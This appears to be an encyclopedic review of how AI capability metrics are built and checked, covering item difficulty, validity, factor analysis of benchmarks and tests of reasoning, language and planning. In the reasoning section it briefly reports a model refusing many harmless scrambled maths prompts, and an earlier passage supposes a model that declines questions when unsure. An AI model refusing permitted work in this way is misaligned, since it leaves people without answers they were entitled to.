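# Cognitive capability metrics for AI systems: reliability, comparability and use in audits

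## What it means to measure a cognitive ability in an AI system

A cognitive capability metric is a number, or a level on a short scale, that represents how well an AI system can reason, plan, interpret images or exercise some other mental ability. The names of these abilities and many of the methods for measuring them come mostly from human psychology. Researchers and AI companies use the metrics to compare models. Governments have begun to want them too, partly to track what AI can do and partly, in the European Union, to decide which models should be subject to extra legal requirements. All of these uses depend on a score meaning roughly what its name suggests, which takes further work to check.

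### Two models that both score 80%

Suppose two language models each answer 80 out of 100 mathematics questions correctly, but model A's questions were primary-school sums and model B's came from a competition for gifted teenagers. Model B is probably much better at mathematics, even though the scores are identical.

This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A single question is an *item*, and a fixed set of items with a scoring rule is a *benchmark*. The 80% is *performance*, the result a system obtained on particular tasks in particular conditions. A *capability*, or ability, is what the system can do across a whole class of tasks, such as mathematics, under suitable conditions. Nobody can observe a capability, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats it as a *construct*, the social scientists' word for a theoretical quantity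 that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly and has to be inferred. If an agency condenses the test results into "mathematics: level 3" for readers who will never see an item, that level is a *capability indicator*. If a law then requires extra safety checks for every model at level 3 or above, level 3 is a *threshold*, and it becomes important whether A and B belong on the same side of it.

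Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. That average gives no informed estimate of the model's chances on an AIME problem known to be very easy or one known to be very hard, and it is a poor guide to performance even on other mathematics benchmarks. Such an average depends on both the benchmark and the system. The problem gets worse as the tasks become less alike. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, points out that computers passed the best humans at chess in the late 1990s but needed another 20 years to reach human level at Go, a game that looks similar.

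The usual remedy is to bring the difficulty of the items into the calculation. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing, places the test-taker and the item on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. Let $a$ be 1, and let the sums all have difficulty 1 and the competition problems difficulty 3. A score of 80% then puts ability about 1.4 above the difficulty of the items, so A's ability is 2.4 and B's is 4.4. Swap the tests, and the formula predicts about 97% for B on the sums and 35% for A on the competition problems. The difficulties here are invented. In practice evaluators estimate them from how a population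 of test-takers did on the items, or rate each item against a written rubric.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) say that a score that ignores what the test items demand does not count as a capability. By this strict standard, many charts with "capabilities" in the title show only performance by subject.

A score depends on the test conditions as well as the items. Model A's score might rise from 80 to 95, with no change to the model, if it is given a calculator, a clearer prompt or three attempts at each question. Evaluators call these choices *elicitation*, and they make low scores hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, concludes that performance depends so heavily on the prompt and the test examples that it is difficult to prove with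 high confidence that a system cannot do something. A high score may be inflated because the model's training data included the test questions. This problem is known as contamination, and according to the same review, most developers do not track or disclose it.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Model B might also have lost some of its 20 marks for a reason unrelated to mathematics. Perhaps it declines to answer when unsure, and the scoring rule counts a refusal as an error. Such a habit is a *propensity*. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do.

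Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate the difference between capability and propensity with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the best allocation but still produce worse ones because it favours one gender or age group. They also argue that the two need different mathematics, because more capability always helps, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. In one of their examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10, so success requires risk aversion that is neither too low nor too high.

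The researchers model this by multiplying two curves of the kind shown above, one that rises at the lower edge of the band and one that falls at the upper edge. Without the upper edge, the model reduces to the ordinary capability formula. They tested it on six families of language models whose tendencies they had deliberately pushed in either direction. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The researchers made the items for measuring propensities easy so that lack of ability would not affect the results. On ordinary benchmarks, ability and propensity both affect the results, so propensity is much harder to isolate.

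### A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing

*Reliability* is the degree to which a metric gives the same result when a measurement is repeated. A system that answers the same question differently on different occasions lacks *consistency*, a property of the system rather than the metric, and this makes a reliable metric harder to build. Even a perfectly consistent system's score depends on which items happen to be in the test. With 100 items, this variation alone gives an 80% score a standard error of four percentage points. A model whose true success rate is exactly 80% would fall below an 80% threshold on more than four in ten such tests.

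*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it names, and a test can have excellent reliability without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes an extreme case that the researchers set up on purpose. They showed models pictures of objects built from blocks and asked how many blocks each contained. In one version, the models chose from five options, and the correct option was always the third. With the pictures removed, Google's Gemma4-31B picked the third option every time and scored 100%. Repeating that test would presumably give 100% again, but would show nothing about the model's perception of objects.

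This kind of flaw can also occur unintentionally. On another task in the same study, which asked for the number of visible floors, three models without pictures answered "3" to everything and got 43% right. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that on benchmarks meant to test visual understanding, models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy without access to the images. Lucky guesses may explain some of that, but a score that stays mostly intact without the pictures is poor evidence of visual ability.

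In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark designers address whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, separating the phenomenon each is supposed to capture from the task, the scoring metric and the claim that follows. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The connection between any of these steps can fail. For instance, AIME is a calculator-free exam, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

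About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. About 53% came with evidence of validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the rough proportions are more reliable than the exact figures.

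A classical check on validity is whether scores on tests of the same supposed ability correlate with one another, and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. If arithmetic, algebra and French vocabulary scores are all strongly correlated across models, the arithmetic and algebra tests may be measuring something much broader than mathematics.

*Comparability* means that equal scores from two tests, languages, laboratories or populations indicate equal ability. It can fail even when a test is valid in its original setting. Model A's sums, rewritten as English word problems, may be a fair test of arithmetic for a model with good English. If the problems are then translated into a language that barely appears in the model's training data, a wrong answer may come from misreading the sentence. The test now partly measures language ability, so 60% in that language does not indicate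 the same arithmetic ability as 60% in English.

A gap in scores between two groups of items does not by itself show which kind of problem is present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. This gap may accurately reflect what the models know, but an indicator called "everyday knowledge" that used only the American questions would still mislead an Ethiopian ministry. The report also describes existing benchmarks as heavily skewed toward English.

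### What arithmetic a score allows

The type of scale determines whether scores can meaningfully be averaged, and whether one model can meaningfully be called twice as able as another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard classification of scales in 1946.

- An ordinal scale gives only an order, so one may rank systems and find the middle one, but differences and averages have no fixed meaning.
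- An interval scale has equal steps, so one may subtract and average but not divide: 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.
- A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length and temperature in kelvins do, so one may divide as well.

A model that scores 80% on a test has answered twice as many items correctly as one that scores 40%, but that does not mean it has twice the ability. In the formula above, with items of equal difficulty, a model that improves from 50% to 80% gains about 1.4 units of ability. One that improves from 80% to 95% gains about 1.6 units, even though its score rises by half as many percentage points.

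Designers can intend a scale to measure more than rank order, but their intention does not ensure that it does. Zhou and colleagues intend their scales to be ratio scales, on which an item at level 6 would be twice as demanding as an item at level 3. However, their raters use verbal descriptions to assign whole numbers from 0 to 5, which appears to be an ordinal procedure. They defend the ratio interpretation partly by tying the levels to how rarely people solve such items, so it depends largely on how well the levels match that rarity.

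### Who wants the scores, and what they need from them

Developers want capability scores to show that a new method beats the last one, and firms considering a system want to know whether it can take over a task. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, add regulators, who need evidence on where to intervene, and public bodies that scrutinise other people's evaluations. They note that the EU AI Act already relies on benchmarks in several provisions, and the European Commission has since received proposals for classifying models by their scores. Auditors have the narrower aim of getting evidence strong enough to support a conclusion that others will rely on.

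The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, wants its AI Capability Indicators to inform policy on education and work. In *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, Staneva describes the project behind them and the hope that non-experts could use the measures as they use the unemployment rate. Staneva writes that "the AI capability measures should be valid, reliable and fair", where fair means that they treat different AI systems equally. This definition covers comparability between AI systems but not between languages or countries. The measures should also be easy to understand, comprehensive, repeatable at regular intervals and relevant to policy. For the OECD, relevance to policy means that the measures compare AI with people.

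Making the measures easy to understand is in tension with making them comprehensive. For users to understand them easily, there should be only five to ten measures, each with a few levels described in words. Staneva sees no conflict, since interested users could still look at the underlying components, but this helps only the users who do so.

Experts who advised the project raised a more basic concern, that the assumptions behind human tests may not hold for machines. A teenager who solves competition problems can almost always do primary-school sums, so an examiner need not check. AI systems, however, have solved very hard mathematics problems and stumbled on basic arithmetic. The 97% predicted for model B on the sums assumes that harder skills imply easier ones, and for a real model it could be badly wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that the construct is useful for machines too if ability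 scores predict success on new tasks, and they report that theirs do. This is a good reply for the kinds of task on which the predictions have been tested, but they have to be tested again for each new kind.

Errors in either direction do damage. An overestimate, as Zhou and colleagues warn, encourages people to use AI where it is not ready, and an underestimate is a particular problem for regulators concerned with safety. Before relying on a score, then, an auditor needs answers to these questions:

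1. What exactly took the test? The answer should include the model's version and settings, the tools it had and any limit on the length of its answers.
2. Which ability does the score stand for, and could a system get the same score without it, by guessing, by remembering the answers or by exploiting the layout?
3. How hard were the items, and does the score take that into account?
4. If another team repeated the test with fresh items of the same kind, how far would the score move, and could it cross the threshold?
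5. Does the scale permit the arithmetic behind the claim, such as an average across abilities?
6. Does the score mean the same thing for every model, language and country that the conclusion covers?
7. If the score is low, how hard did the evaluators try to get a better one?

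## How frameworks divide cognition into separate abilities

Anyone who scores "reasoning" separately assumes that it is distinct enough from language, memory and planning to be measured on its own. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about where such boundaries lie in people, and most AI frameworks start from their answers.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges human abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as induction or scanning a page for a shape. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), visual processing and short-term memory. The top layer is a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*. Papers that use the theory differ on the number of broad abilities.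 *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), one of the proposals to the European Commission, counts 10, along with over 70 narrow abilities. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the number of broad abilities at about 16.

The layers came out of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Suppose a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and algebra. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, the two mathematical tests also correlate at 0.7, and every verbal test correlates with every mathematical test at 0.4. The analyst models a person's score on test $i$ as

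$$x_i = \ell_{i1} f_1 + \ell_{i2} f_2 + e_i$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the person's standing on two hidden factors, the loadings $\ell$ say how strongly the test depends on each factor, and $e_i$ covers whatever is peculiar to that test. No single factor can reproduce this pattern of correlations. Two factors can, one verbal and one mathematical, provided that they correlate with each other at about 0.57. That correlation needs explaining too, and a general factor above the two would explain it. CHC theory is roughly the result of doing this with many large sets of tests.

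In people, scores on almost all cognitive tests correlate positively, a pattern known as the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac give the average correlation as 0.45 to 0.50 and say that the general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores.

Burden and colleagues report that critics of CHC think it relies too heavily on factor analysis and oversimplifies cognition. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences and Robert Sternberg's triarchic theory leave more room for creativity, practical problem solving and emotional intelligence. Factor analysis can also find only abilities that the tests measure, so a battery without a music test will never produce a musical factor. A general factor also need not correspond to any single thing in the mind. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) mention in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that abilities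 may also correlate because complex tasks tend to need several of them at once.

### What AI frameworks kept and what they changed

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to CHC. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains come from CHC's broad abilities, and each counts for 10% of the total score. Three of the ten are kinds of memory: working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57% overall but earned only 8 of the 30 points available for memory. If memory were one of eight equally weighted domains, the same results would give about 65%.

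In 2021, Tolan and colleagues expanded on CHC to draw up a list of 14 abilities, which Burden and colleagues reproduce. It includes navigation, emotion and self-control, and modelling other minds. Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), the method of Zhou and colleagues, rates how much of each ability a test item demands. Its abilities come from human testing, research on animal cognition and AI benchmarks. ADeLe has 18 dimensions. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the method, lists 16 of them: 11 abilities and 5 fields of knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, describe how long and how unusual an item is.

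The OECD framework has nine domains, which include creativity, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence because its indicators are meant to cover robots as well as language models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's taxonomy of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, such as attention and learning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on those eight.

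| Framework | Reasoning | Language | Planning | Perception | Metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolan and colleagues (14 abilities) | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Split: comprehension and expression; communication | Merged with sequential decision-making and acting | Split: visual; auditory | Merged with confidence assessment |
| OECD (9 domains) | Merged into problem solving, partly into language | Own domain | No domain of its own; partly in problem solving | Vision only | Merged with critical thinking |
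| Hendrycks and colleagues (10 domains) | On-the-spot reasoning; mathematics separate | Reading and writing; speech under auditory processing | Merged into reasoning | Split: visual; auditory | Omitted |
| Zhou and colleagues (18 dimensions) | Split: logical; quantitative | Split: verbal comprehension; verbal expression | Omitted | Omitted | Split: calibration; critical thinking; spotting relevant information |
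| Burnell and colleagues, Google DeepMind (10 faculties) | Own faculty | Split between perception and generation | Merged into executive functions | Own faculty | Own faculty |

The frameworks differ most in where they place planning. A model that reasons well but plans badly would lose marks for reasoning under *A Definition of AGI* and for executive functions under the DeepMind taxonomy. ADeLe has no separate scale for planning. The frameworks also disagree about what counts as cognition. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score, but the DeepMind taxonomy leaves it out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The taxonomy also leaves out creativity, on the grounds that it is hard to judge objectively, whereas the OECD gives it a scale.

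### Where an invented citation belongs

Suppose a user asks a language model for a paper on sleep and exam results, and the model cites one that does not exist. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this error, called a *hallucination*, under memory, because they count avoiding hallucinations as part of retrieving knowledge precisely. In the DeepMind taxonomy, it fits under at least two abilities. Memory includes knowledge of the literature, while metacognition includes calibrating one's confidence and judging where a piece of information came from.

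Three of the OECD's five-level scales cover hallucination or related abilities. The memory scale places the resolution of hallucinations at level 5, which represents full human equivalence. The language scale also places critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale places the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The same improvement could therefore correspond to level 3 on one scale and level 5 on another. The OECD acknowledges this discrepancy and says that future versions may need to harmonise the scales.

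Follow-up questions would help locate the fault. If the user supplies half of a real title and the model now gives the correct reference, the model had stored the information but failed to retrieve it. If no suitable paper exists, even a perfect memory would have had nothing to return, and the fault is a failure of metacognition, because the model didn't notice this. If the model, when asked separately, rates its own citation as probably false, its monitoring worked but it failed to act on the result. That could be a weakness in what the DeepMind researchers call metacognitive control, or a propensity to answer every question.

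Language is the least convincing category for an invented reference, which is usually flawless as writing. The error belongs there only if language ability includes saying true things. Metacognition seems the best fit for the typical case, but *A Definition of AGI* has no such domain and has to classify the error as a memory failure. A developer who took that label literally might try to fix the problem by training the model on more papers.

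### The argument that human divisions carry over to machines

The case for using human categories goes roughly like this:

1. Human abilities really do divide along lines like these.
2. A task makes the same demands on whatever solves it, so a puzzle that takes planning from a person takes planning from a machine.
3. AI systems differ from one another along the same lines as people do.
4. A system's score on one of these abilities therefore predicts how it will do on new tasks that demand it.

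The claim that human cognition divides into separate abilities is reasonably well supported, despite the disputes over the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. The DeepMind researchers also rely on brain imaging and studies of patients, which do not depend on factor analysis.

The claim about tasks is weaker, because machines can often reach the answer another way. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes working memory, but doing it with a calculator takes very little. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly point out that questions about historical events don't test the memory of a system that can search the internet. They also had to add text perception, an ability with no direct human equivalent, because language models take in text without seeing or touching it. They expect that some parts of human cognition will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have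 abilities people lack.

Researchers have run factor analyses with models in place of people to test whether AI systems differ from one another along the same dimensions as humans do.

### One factor or many

Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor (0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum), although a second method better suited to small samples gave much the same factors. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. This is hard to explain if a single ability underlies all the scores. The factors also differ from CHC's, because "language modelling" is largely skill at predicting the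 next word of a text, which human intelligence tests do not measure.

Ilić and Gignac tested CHC's divisions by sorting 12 tests into four of its broad abilities and analysing the scores of 591 AI models. The four-ability statistical model failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations between tests may explain the failure. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, and a set of elementary mathematics questions were both supposed to measure fluid reasoning, but they correlated at only 0.45. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, a sentence-completion test classed under reading and writing. The data did fit a statistical model with a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

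Those models are now old, but several analyses from 2026 also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 12 benchmarks and the 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) that had scores on all of them. Zhu's analysis also retained only one factor, and the first principal component, which is similar to a factor, accounted for 79% of the variance. In contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors, using data that, according to Zhu, covered 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

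Part of this disagreement comes from how each study decided which factors to keep. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variance than would be expected from random data of the same size. The first factor explained as much variance as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The second explained slightly less than one benchmark's worth, and with only 96 rows of data, chance alone could produce about 1.6. Zhu's result therefore shows that a second factor did not stand out from noise, not that none exists. *From Benchmarks to Skills* used different rules, and its 44 benchmarks gave it a better chance of finding separate factors.

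The choice of tests also affects the result. The five benchmarks behind the 90% figure did not include MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. In the same study, MMLU-Pro scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on a coding test. Extra factors can also be artefacts. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed individual questions, with the number of factors set at three, and each factor largely corresponded to one source benchmark. Such a factor could reflect an ability, or the format or style of one set of questions.

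It is also unclear what the general factor represents. Among children aged 6 to 16, scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing would all correlate strongly, mostly because older children do better at everything. Size and release date may have a similar effect on language models' scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the variance shared by the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true drop could be zero.

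Zhu then tested whether several factors predict a model's score on an unseen benchmark better than its average score on the others. For four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work, the average alone explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. With another family of prediction methods, which fitted worse overall, the average predicted better than the factors. On this evidence, one number captures most of the differences between current models, and a profile of abilities probably adds a little.

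### Related models, and taxonomies without factors

All of these studies treat models like people sampled independently from a population, but many models share training data, and many are modified copies of the same parent. If fifty models descend from one parent trained heavily on law and medicine, legal and medical scores may correlate across the sample for reasons that have little to do with how the abilities are organised. The fifty models also provide much less information than fifty unrelated ones, so the results look more certain than they are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population changes too quickly for factors to be stable.

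Removing near-duplicate models helps with only part of the problem. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly by comparing names, and got similar results from two larger samples. When Zhu kept one configuration per model, the general factor's share rose to 90.2%, so duplicates had not created it. But models with different names can still have learned from much the same text, and neither procedure corrects for that.

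A defender of human categories can reply that a taxonomy can be useful without matching a factor structure. A car inspection form lists brakes, tyres and lights separately. Their condition probably correlates strongly across cars, because old cars are worn everywhere, but a single wear score would not be enough, because bad brakes and a dead light call for different repairs. The DeepMind researchers present their taxonomy as a practical framework and make no claim about the mechanisms inside a system. Zhou and colleagues chose general capabilities meaningful to humans, and they calculate a model's profile from its own answers, so the profile does not depend on which other models are in the sample.

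This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the claim that AI systems differ from one another in the same ways people do, and with it much of the support that CHC's record could provide. Hendrycks and colleagues justify their framework by calling CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. But that validation comes from human test-takers, and CHC's groupings failed the one direct test on language models described above. Each ability score is therefore justified only if it predicts something about AI systems that a simple average misses. The DeepMind researchers accept that this has yet to be shown for their ten faculties.

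A framework could also reasonably start from the weaknesses of machines instead of human psychology. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) builds its five categories around recurring weaknesses, such as failing to keep a stable memory or to pursue a goal over a long period. This approach may suit an engineer better than CHC does, but it would suit the OECD less well. The OECD's indicators are supposed to compare AI with people, and a list of machine faults would need revising whenever developers fixed one.

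## How reasoning, language, planning, perception and metacognition are tested

An ability's score comes from particular test items and a rule for marking them, whichever framework names the ability. Reasoning and planning are the easiest to mark, because a computer can often check the answer. Existing tests cover metacognition much less well, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list it among the faculties with large gaps in coverage.

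### Reasoning

The DeepMind taxonomy defines reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles. Many reasoning tests use mathematics, where people can usually agree on the right answer.

Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe MathArena, a platform that draws its questions from newly published research papers. On its ArXivMath benchmark, a model finds a final answer, such as a number or a formula, and another language model judges whether it matches the paper's. On ArXivLean, the model writes a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The best model on the platform in autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, had an expected score of 80.6% across the current benchmarks, compared with a little under 20% for GPT-5, the top model a year earlier.

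A model can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. For example, when asked for the largest prime factor of 91, it might write that 91 is 7 × 13 and that 13 must be prime because it is odd. It would still get full marks on a test that scores only the final answer.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reach the right answer through a flawed proof. Former olympiad contestants and national finalists judged the whole argument in solutions that had reached the known answer to a competition problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when the proof had to be correct as well, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Two judges who marked the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. Marking error could therefore account for much of Gemini's loss but not o3's.

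*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports much higher figures, of 50–69%, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It counted a right answer as flawed if its reasoning scored below 0.8 for soundness, so the figures depend on that cut-off. The model that did worst may also have written longer explanations, which leave more room for mistakes.

Testers also probe reasoning by changing a question in ways that should not affect the answer. For example, a careless solver might subtract when asked, "Ana picks 12 apples, of which 3 are rather small. How many has she picked?" *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a survey of such tests, reports that adding one irrelevant clause like this cut accuracy on school mathematics by up to 65% in the 2024 study GSM-Symbolic. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that even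 swapping characters' names or writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5" made three widely used models flip their answers on 28.8–45.1% of problems.

The flip rate can be high even when the average score stays the same. If 15% of answers go from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right, 30% have flipped and the average is unchanged. Some answers would also flip if the evaluator asked the same question again, so evaluators need to compare the flip rate with the rate for repeated, unchanged questions.

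In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made harsher changes to problems from AIME, the American mathematics competition. They reversed the letters of each word, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid or interleaved it with another problem, and told the model how to undo the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 kept most of their accuracy. The five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worse, with average accuracy losses of up to 54%. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled prompts, and these refusals reflect its propensities more than its mathematical ability.

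The researchers argue that their changes don't affect the difficulty, since a person with pen and paper can easily undo them. That seems doubtful for a language model, which processes text in chunks of several letters and may find reversing a word harder than the algebra. A model that scores as well on the altered problems could also still be relying on memory, because the numbers and answers match the published versions and it could unscramble the text and recall the solution. Changing the numbers tests for this, but sometimes makes the arithmetic harder.

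### Language

Language ability includes understanding text or speech (comprehension) and producing language that suits its purpose (expression). Comprehension is simpler to score. Belebele, a reading test that researchers at Meta released in 2023, has the same short passages and four-option questions in 122 language varieties, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing scores about 25% on average. A model may do better than that without the passage if it already knows the facts in it, so a careful evaluator would also run the questions without the passages.

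Tests of expression have no single correct answer. There are many good summaries of a news article, for example, so an evaluator has to compare the model's version with a reference text, pay human raters or use another language model as the judge. That choice can affect the results a good deal. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. For benchmarks of comprehension, reasoning and refusal, it examined whether two benchmarks ranked models alike because they shared a concept or because they shared a marking format. Both mattered, but format was about twice as strong a predictor (0.275 against 0.138 in a joint regression). When the study divided marking formats only into language-model judges and everything else, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

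In the same study, summarisation was the only capability whose rankings differed from the rest. Writing a good summary may be a distinct ability, but given how much the marking format matters, the difference could also come from how evaluators score summaries.

Tests in other languages often measure language and another ability together. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) contains altered school mathematics problems in Bangla. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B got 89.82% right on one type of alteration, "problem understanding", so it evidently reads Bangla well enough for simple word problems. On another type, "critical thinking", the six models tested scored between 6.6% and 31.8%, which the paper treats as a lack of reasoning ability. In GSM-Plus, the English benchmark whose name it shares, critical-thinking items leave out a fact needed for the solution, and the right response is to notice that it is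 missing. If the Bangla items work the same way, the low scores reflect metacognition as much as reasoning and are weak evidence of how well the models understand Bangla.

To isolate the language component of a non-English test, an evaluator can also give the model the same items in English. A difference in scores would suggest that the language affected performance, as long as the translation had not changed the items' difficulty.

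### Planning

Planning is finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It has the most exact definition of the five abilities. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, $G$ the set of states that satisfy the goal, and $\gamma(s, a)$ the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, which is undefined if the action is impossible there. A plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$ produces the states

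$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

The plan is *executable* if every step is defined, and *valid* if it is executable and $s_T$ is in $G$.

A program called a validator can check whether a plan is executable and reaches its goal, without an expert or a judge model, and it accepts any valid plan, however unusual. Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris and the package must get to London. The plan "load, drive, unload" is valid. "Drive, load, unload" is not executable, because by the time of loading the truck is in London and the package is still in Paris. "Load, drive" is executable but doesn't reach the goal, because it leaves the package in the truck.

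*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to language models, using two classic planning problems, stacking blocks and delivering packages. Because a model's training data might contain many solved examples, the benchmark also includes versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the familiar names. This change makes no difference to a conventional planning program. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems but only 52.8% of a renamed set and 37.3% of a set with freshly randomised names. PlanBench has since become too easy for the better models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench datasets, including renamed ones.

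Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems than PlanBench. Their block problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and can need more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds and compared the models with planning programs that had won an international competition in 2023.

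| System | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

The effect of renaming shrinks as the models improve, from total failure for GPT-4.1 to a loss of about 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, which could have raised its score. In that case, renaming should have hurt less on those four kinds, but Gemini lost seven tasks on them and seven on the four it never recognised. The comparison is rough because the problems differ in other ways, but it gives no sign that recognition helped.

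Some planning tests present tasks in a formal planning language and supply all the information at the start. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) instead describes 50 tasks in ordinary English and keeps the formal version hidden for checking. In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan. In another, it acted step by step, could inspect the current state at any time, and failed immediately if it tried an impossible action. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when writing a complete plan, but no more than 40% when acting step by step.

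Acting should have been no harder than writing a plan, because an agent could request the full task description, write the same plan as before and carry it out. The researchers prove that the call limit allows this. The shortfall therefore comes from how the agents behaved. They changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended when the agent tried an impossible action. The percentages are a poor guide to the best models, since the four models tested included the older, lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Even so, the results show that a score for written plans can overstate how well a system will plan while acting.

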